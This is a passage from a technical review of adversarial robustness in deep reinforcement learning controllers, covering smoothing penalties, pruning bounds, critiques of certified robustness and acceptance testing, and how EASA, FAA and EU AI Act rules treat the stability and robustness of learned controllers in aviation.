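$$L_T = \left\lVert \frac{u_t - u_{t-1}}{\epsilon + \tanh(u_t + u_{t-1})} \right\rVert^2$$

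Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A steady rise of 0, 1, 2 incurs no penalty, while the sequence 0, 1, 0 incurs a very large one because the numerator is −2 and the denominator is almost zero.

The table shows results for PPO without and with ASAP. A lower oscillation score means smoother actions.

| Task | Oscillation score | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.309 → 0.221 | 173 → 201 |
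| Pendulum | 0.383 → 0.318 | −169 → −179 |
| Reacher | 0.034 → 0.028 | −5.7 → −5.4 |
| Ant | 1.497 → 1.092 | 1,434 → 2,574 |
| Hopper | 1.709 → 0.179 | 2,902 → 2,691 |
| Walker | 1.764 → 0.345 | 2,654 → 3,128 |

Oscillation fell by 43% on average when Kwak and Hwang used PPO, and by 28% when they used SAC. They suggest that the Hopper policy lost reward because it sometimes has to change its action quickly. That is plausible, but the drop in reward is small compared with the spread of about 1,000 between results. In a more realistic simulation with noisy observations, a robot arm's average distance from its target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm.

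These are good results for reducing motor wear and improving precision, but only weak evidence of stability under input error, because Kwak and Hwang didn't search for harmful observations. A faulty or compromised sensor can report a state that couldn't have followed from the previous one, and ASAP's penalty doesn't cover such readings.

### Pruning improves a bound

Pruning removes connections from a network by setting their weights to zero, usually to make it smaller and faster. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove that it also can't worsen a certain bound on the return lost to an attack:

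$$\text{lost return} \le \alpha\, c\, \tilde{L}\, \varepsilon$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the very large one from Zhang and colleagues' theorem, and $c$ depends on how the policy turns the network's outputs into action probabilities. $\tilde{L}$ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, calculated by multiplying the sizes of its layers' weights. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of those sizes, so it can't increase the bound.

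The theorem doesn't fully support the paper's title, because a smaller upper bound on the Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a more robust policy. Suppose two hidden units both pass on a positive input $x$, and the output is ten times the first minus ten times the second. The output is always zero. Removing the second unit's connection to the output changes the output to $10x$, which raises the true Lipschitz constant from 0 to 10 even though the bound $\tilde{L}$ falls from 20 to about 14.

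Pedley and colleagues also describe a trade-off. They compare the pruned policy under attack with any reference policy that faces no attack, and bound the shortfall by three terms:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \underbrace{\text{shortfall before pruning}}_{\text{without an attack}} + \underbrace{\alpha\, c\, \mathcal{L}_{par} \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert}_{\text{cost of pruning}} + \underbrace{\alpha\, c\, \tilde{L}'\, \varepsilon}_{\text{cost of the attack}}$$

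Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, $\mathcal{L}_{par}$ is how strongly the outputs react to that change, and $\tilde{L}'$ is the value of $\tilde{L}$ after pruning. Pruning raises the second term and lowers the third, so a moderate amount of pruning may work best.

The experiments support this pattern. The best balance came from removing 30–50% of the weights in Hopper and Walker2d, and 50–70% in HalfCheetah. Performance under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of unpruned policies, which already used Zhang and colleagues' penalty. In Walker2d, however, robustness collapsed once pruning passed 50%. Moderate pruning therefore seems useful, but pruning can also hurt robustness. The theorem doesn't rule this out, partly because it assumes that the remaining weights stay fixed, whereas in the experiments they kept changing during training.

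### Less sensitive to some changes, more to others

Ezgi Korkmaz has argued that robust training moves a policy's weaknesses instead of removing them. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared ordinary Atari policies with SA-DDQN policies, which are trained with Zhang and colleagues' Q-learning penalty. Korkmaz calls the SA-DDQN policies "adversarially trained", although their training penalises sensitivity instead of attacking whole episodes.

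The study used the Carlini–Wagner attack to look for the smallest image change that switched the policy's action, then split each change into spatial frequencies. High frequencies are fine patterns that vary from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are broad patterns such as a gradual change in brightness. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the changes that fooled the SA-DDQN policies contained more low-frequency patterns. Korkmaz concludes that these policies may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes.

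The result shows that the penalised policies are most sensitive to broad, low-frequency changes, but not that they are more sensitive to them than ordinary policies are. Suppose an ordinary policy switches its action after a fine-patterned change of size 1 or a broad change of size 5, and a penalised policy switches after a fine-patterned change of size 20 or a broad change of size 10. The smallest harmful change is fine-patterned for the ordinary policy and broad for the penalised one, yet the penalised policy tolerates broad changes twice as large.

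In a second test, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much the action's estimated value fell. In Pong, the ordinary policy's sensitivity was as spread out as if about 2,500 pixels mattered equally, compared with about four for the SA-DDQN policy. An error in those few pixels could therefore affect the SA-DDQN policy far more than an average over the image suggests.

Korkmaz tested how natural image changes affect policies in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023). The table shows each policy's loss in score, measured over ten runs, where 0 means the policy kept its normal score and 1 means it fell to the game's minimum.

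| Game and change | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| BankHeist, compression | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| BankHeist, blur | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| BankHeist, rotation by 1.4° | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pong, brightness and contrast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pong, compression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Pong, blur | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
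| Pong, rotation by 3° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

These figures don't show that robust training makes policies more fragile. Most of the changes ruined every policy, so the test couldn't distinguish between the policies. Blurring hardly affected the SA-DDQN policy in BankHeist.

The better evidence comes from varying the strength of each change. When Korkmaz raised the brightness by 3.1 to 20, the robustly trained policy lost almost all of its performance, while the ordinary one was nearly unaffected. Weaker versions of some other changes, including rotation, also did more damage to robustly trained policies than to ordinary ones. Korkmaz concludes that policies described as "certified robust" can be less robust than ordinary ones.

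No certificate failed in these tests, because the certificates covered only changes of at most 1/255 to each pixel. If brightness ran from 0 to 255, as is usual, even the smallest brightness increase tested was three times this limit. The rotations also went far beyond it. The criticism still matters because replacing an ordinary policy with a certified one could make a robot less reliable when the lighting changes.

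No one else seems to have repeated Korkmaz's comparison. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the finding, but it is also by Korkmaz. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* tested an attack that changed the content of images, for example by removing a pedestrian. When every frame was attacked, policies trained with robustness penalties did better than an ordinary policy in Freeway but worse in a driving simulator. This was a different kind of test, but it also suggests that the benefit of robust training depends on the task and the type of change.

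### The training target can't be the acceptance test

A measure is weaker evidence of safety once policies have been trained to improve it, because training can raise the score without improving what the score was meant to indicate. In Zhang and colleagues' Hopper experiments, for example, the training penalty limits changes in the action. A policy trained with this penalty kept 93% of its reward under an attack designed to change the action as much as possible, but only 33% under one designed to cause low-value actions. It still did better than an ordinary policy under both attacks, but the first test alone made it look much more robust than it was.

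Andam and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, with thousands of learned attackers for each training method and task. The table shows returns without an attack and under the most damaging of three types of attack. The WocaR method favours actions with a good worst-case value.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with fixed weight | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Penalty with adjustable weight | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
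| RADIAL | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| RADIAL with penalty | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| WocaR | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR with penalty | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |

Adding the penalty on action changes to RADIAL or WocaR helped in both tasks. With the penalty alone, however, the policy lost 93% of its return in Walker2d. The adjustable weight was meant to keep the loss in Hopper below 20%, but the strongest attack caused a loss of 53%. One reason may be that the training method leaves out part of the bound and estimates the rest from samples.

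Selecting policies by their test scores causes a similar problem. For each method, Andam and colleagues reported the policy that did best under attack, so even these scores are probably a little too high. Testing the chosen policies against new attackers would remove this bias.

A valid proof of robustness holds even if the policy was trained to make the proof possible. If SortRL's certificate rules out a switch of action for input changes of up to 1/255, no attack of that size can cause one. The certificate isn't evidence about how the policy handles blur or changes in brightness, or about whether its original action was safe.

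Engineers need acceptance tests that they did not use to train or select the policy. For a policy trained to limit action changes, they could count collisions while an attacker trained against the finished policy alters its inputs, then repeat the count with natural changes such as glare or a tilted camera. Comparing results between studies is still difficult. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library of standard attacks and defences, describes current evaluation as fragmented and inconsistent. A shared benchmark would help, but if developers tune their policies to it, they will need new acceptance tests. They also have to repeat the tests after any retraining, because each update can change where the policy is unsafe.

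## What certification rules ask of learned controllers

Before a learned policy can control a passenger aircraft, a public authority has to accept the evidence that the policy is safe. Aviation has some of the most detailed rules for learned components, although those rules don't yet fully cover policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Certifying a product

In aviation, a certificate is a legal document, not a mathematical bound. An authority issues it once an applicant, usually the manufacturer, has shown that a design meets the safety rules. The authority considers the whole product, including its sensors, backup systems, crew procedures and maintenance. A theorem about the policy could be part of the evidence, but it wouldn't show that the sensors' errors stay within the perturbation budget.

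Aviation has numerical safety targets. On a large aeroplane, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers apply such targets to hardware faults but not to software mistakes, which cause the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. For software, they follow a development process that gets stricter with the seriousness of a possible failure, from level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety, to level A, where it could be catastrophic.

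In that process, engineers trace each piece of code back to a written requirement, which nobody can do for the individual weights of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed adding "learning assurance". Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024, defines this as the planned work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must also meet its requirements, work on new data and be robust.

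Issue 02 is non-binding guidance that mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and leaves reinforcement learning for a later issue. It is still a good indication of what EASA will want from a learned controller, because the terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make it the basis of the new rules. EASA says it will not initially accept any supervised model at level A or B.

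### Stability and robustness in EASA's terms

EASA calls a model stable if small changes to its input keep its output nearly the same:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert < \delta \ \Rightarrow\ \lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert < \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ limits the input change and $\varepsilon$ limits the output change, so $\varepsilon$ is not the perturbation budget. Control engineers usually call a closed loop "stable" if it returns to its target, but this definition covers only a single decision.

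Suppose a policy steers a taxiing aircraft, and its position reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 m. An applicant might set $\delta$ at 0.5 m and $\varepsilon$ at 2° of steering. A policy that steers 3° for each metre from the centreline passes, since the error changes its steering by at most 1.5°. A policy that steers 10° left or 10° right, depending on which side of the centreline the aircraft is on, fails near the centreline. A policy that always steers straight ahead passes for any $\varepsilon$, but it can't follow a bend in the taxiway.

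EASA therefore requires robustness as well as stability, and defines it as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions". This includes generalisation, or how well the model performs on new data, and performance in adverse conditions, which include rare situations, inputs unlike the training data and adversarial inputs.

A policy that chooses between discrete actions can't meet the stability definition at the boundary between two actions, where its output jumps. EASA asks applicants to test "singular points", where a function stops being well-behaved, and an applicant could include these boundaries. Evidence that both actions are safe there would be useful, since the policy can't avoid switching.

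### The evidence EASA accepts

EASA sets separate objectives for the trained model and for the "inference model", the version engineers convert to run on the aircraft's hardware. In the table, an edge case has a rare value for one operating condition, and a corner case has rare values for several at once.

| Objective | What the applicant checks | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Analysis of how changes to the training data, random starting weights or settings affect the result |
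| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Tests with expected input changes, such as sensor noise, in normal, edge and corner cases and at singular points |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model | Tests in edge and corner cases, on inputs unlike the training data and on adversarial inputs |
| IMP-06 | Whether conversion has harmed the model's properties | Specific verification methods, such as formal proofs |
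| IMP-09 | Stability of the inference model | The same kinds of test as for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the inference model | Tests in edge and corner cases and on inputs unlike the training data |

The stability tests have to cover the whole operational design domain. CORE-RL derived this domain from its test results. EASA instead expects the applicant to define it as part of the design, including the range and distribution of each operating condition and how the conditions depend on each other.

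For performance, EASA asks for coverage of every pair of operating conditions. If engineers divide each of ten conditions, such as wind and visibility, into five ranges, there are 1,125 pairs of ranges to cover. Covering every combination of all ten conditions would take almost ten million tests. Testing pairs is a sensible compromise, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet surface and worn markings.

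The list for the inference model leaves out adversarial inputs. Applicants would be wise to test the model on them anyway, because conversion often rounds the network's weights. If two actions have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one is higher, so an attack that failed on the trained model may succeed on the version in the aircraft. A thorough check under IMP-06 might reveal this, but only if the applicant lists resistance to such attacks among the properties to preserve.

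### Empirical, statistical and formal methods

EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. Its final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers three test cases: transcribing air traffic control instructions, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. EASA (2024) says the findings also support its rulemaking and its work on industry standards.

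Empirical methods test a model on altered inputs. The MLEAP Consortium distinguishes changes to an image's pixels from changes to objects, scenes and whole scenarios. For a taxiing aircraft, examples of each, in order, might be camera noise, an unfamiliar vehicle, a crowded apron and a vehicle that pulls out from behind another. A small max-norm ball covers only pixel changes, so a policy that passes every test within it may still fail when objects, scenes or scenarios change.

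Statistical methods try to bound the difference between a model's error rate in development and in use. One classical bound, which EASA quotes, depends on the number of training examples $N$ and on a measure of model complexity called the VC dimension, $d$:

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here, $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong. With $d = 10{,}000$, a million examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. A separate test set gives a much better estimate, whose precision depends on the number of test cases and not on the model's complexity.

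The MLEAP Consortium reports that certain measures based on the size of a network's weights are negatively correlated with how well the network generalises, so a better score on some of these bounds can accompany worse generalisation.

In 2024, EASA called formal methods promising but limited to local evaluations, meaning small regions around particular inputs. This is fair for large image networks but too pessimistic for small control policies. Verifiers can search much larger regions for the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. EASA also suggests using formal tools to find adversarial inputs and then retraining the model on them. Those inputs cannot then be used to test the retrained model independently, and EASA notes that going back to change the data or training may require a new test set.

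ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard on assessing the robustness of neural networks, covers the same three families of methods, and its second part is about formal methods. The MLEAP Consortium cautions that ISO/IEC standards can define robustness differently from EASA, so a result that meets one definition may not meet the other.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning later.

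The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026 but had not published as of September, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper is the first EASA guidance to include reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) released it in June for ten weeks of comments. It also covers advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. This category would include many uses of learned controllers. Because the guidance is only proposed, a manufacturer can't yet rely on it as a settled route to approval.

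The main industry standard, ED-324, is also unfinished. EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, is writing it jointly with the engineering association SAE, which calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, lists ED-324 as a draft due by 31 December 2026. It also lists a draft report on reinforcement learning, with an analysis of the gaps in ED-324, due by 30 June 2027.

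Reinforcement learning needs separate treatment because rules for supervised learning assume a fixed set of examples with correct answers. For ACAS Xu, the MLEAP Consortium could compare a network with the lookup tables it was meant to reproduce, but most control policies have no such reference. A policy's actions also affect which observations it receives, so a test set collected with an older policy may leave out situations that a new one creates. Small errors can also build up over an episode even if the policy passes a stability test at each decision.

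In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied more on individual applications than on general guidance. Its final report on a research project that ran from 2021 to September 2024, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), reviews current methods of verification and validation. It concludes that assurance and certification both need significant advances before AI can safely take on critical functions, and calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in the models and for new standards and certification processes specific to AI. This assessment may not reflect verifiers developed since the research ended.

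The FAA report also covers run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the learned controller and can switch to a simpler, trusted one. This could make certification easier, because safety depends less on the learned policy. But the monitor has to detect danger early enough for the backup to work. If the monitor and the learned controller share a faulty sensor, the monitor may not detect the problem.

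### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their developers must, where appropriate, protect them against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no numerical limits for these requirements.

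These duties apply to aircraft mainly through aviation law. Article 108 of the Act amended the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026 or August 2027. The EU Council gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

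### From evidence to claims

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks this claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. The table lists the strongest claim that each kind of evidence about a policy can reasonably support.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action change under altered inputs | In the tests, errors within the sensor's tolerance changed the action by no more than a stated amount | Whether a worse error exists, and whether the original action was safe |
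| Reward under attack | The tested attacks reduced the return by no more than a stated amount | Whether a stronger attack exists, and whether the reward reflects safety |
| Unsafe share of the input space | The policy breaks a stated rule on no more than a stated share of a region | How often the policy receives those inputs |
| Certified bound on an action or the return | No input change within the budget can switch the action or push the expected return below the bound | Whether real errors stay within the budget, and whether the action or return is safe |
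| Proof about whole trajectories | The system never enters an unsafe state within the model's limits | Whether the model matches the real aircraft |
| Statistical test of many runs | The failure rate is below a stated limit, at a stated confidence, in the tested conditions | Whether conditions in use match the tests |

Action change corresponds most closely to EASA's stability objectives, and tests under attack correspond to its robustness objectives. Reward under attack is the hardest measure to use in a safety case, because a regulator needs to know about collisions and other failures rather than reward scores. It is more useful earlier, when developers are looking for weaknesses to fix. If they also record safety failures during the same attacks, the results become much more relevant to the safety case.

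An applicant can combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose the applicant claims that the taxiing aircraft leaves the taxiway in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs. Testing this directly at 90% confidence would take about 230,000 runs without a failure. Alternatively, the applicant could prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway whenever its position error is below 50 cm, and then show that larger errors occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 runs, which is half the allowed failure rate. The other half would cover conditions the proof leaves out, such as ice, and would need separate evidence.

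Showing that large errors are that rare would take about 460,000 runs without a large error, twice as many as the direct test requires. But engineers could do these runs without the learned policy, by recording the sensor's errors on ordinary aircraft with human pilots, and could reuse the recordings for later versions of the policy.

### Evidence after retraining

EASA doesn't currently accept models that keep learning in service, so the weights of an approved policy stay fixed. If developers adapt a trained model to a new task by training it further, EASA's guidance applies objectives LM-01 to LM-15 to the adapted model, including those on stability and robustness. In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates.

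This caution is technically justified because a retrained policy with the same average reward may fail on inputs that the old one handled safely. Corsi and colleagues found that the set of unsafe inputs can change during training and differ between policies with nearly identical scores.

LM-11, the objective on the stability of the learning algorithm, doesn't remove this problem. It covers whether small changes to the training data or settings produce a similar model. In reinforcement learning, a small difference early in training can change the policy's actions, which then change the data it learns from. An applicant who compares only the final scores could conclude that training is stable even if the unsafe inputs differ between runs.

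Some evidence gathered for the old policy may still be useful. Recordings of sensor errors and a tested model of how the aircraft moves remain valid if the new policy takes the aircraft into similar conditions. Engineers can reuse their test scenarios, but they have to run them again with the new policy and retrain any adversary that was trained to exploit the old one.

A proof about a network can sometimes be reused after the network is updated. Suppose a verifier has shown that one action scores at least 0.3 higher than every other action for all inputs in a region. If engineers can prove that an update changes no score in that region by more than 0.1, that action still leads by at least 0.1, so the network must still choose it. This is more likely to work when engineers round a network's weights than when they train it further, because further training can change the scores much more.

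### Why there is no numerical limit

EASA's 2024 guidance has applicants choose their own measures of stability and robustness and define the acceptable levels, which EASA says generally depend on the use. It sets no maximum sensitivity. The input changes in the stability tests should be typical of the system's operating conditions.

A universal limit on sensitivity would make little sense, since a Lipschitz constant depends on the units of the inputs and some tasks, such as emergency braking, need a sharp change of action. The effect of an action change can also vary greatly with speed. Suppose an aircraft has 15 m between its nose wheel and main wheels, and a sensor error shifts its steering by 2° for two seconds. It drifts about 12 cm sideways at 5 m/s and about 1 m at 15 m/s. A limit of 2° might therefore be stricter than necessary near the gate and too loose on a fast, narrow taxiway.

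Applicants who set their own limit could measure their policy first and then choose a limit that it already meets, so the authority has to check that the limit follows from what the aircraft needs. EASA suggests that other regulators ask, among other questions, how the evidence relates to the safety assessment. For the taxiing aircraft, the applicant should be able to use the aircraft's speed and the width of the taxiway to explain why the limit is 2° and not 4°.
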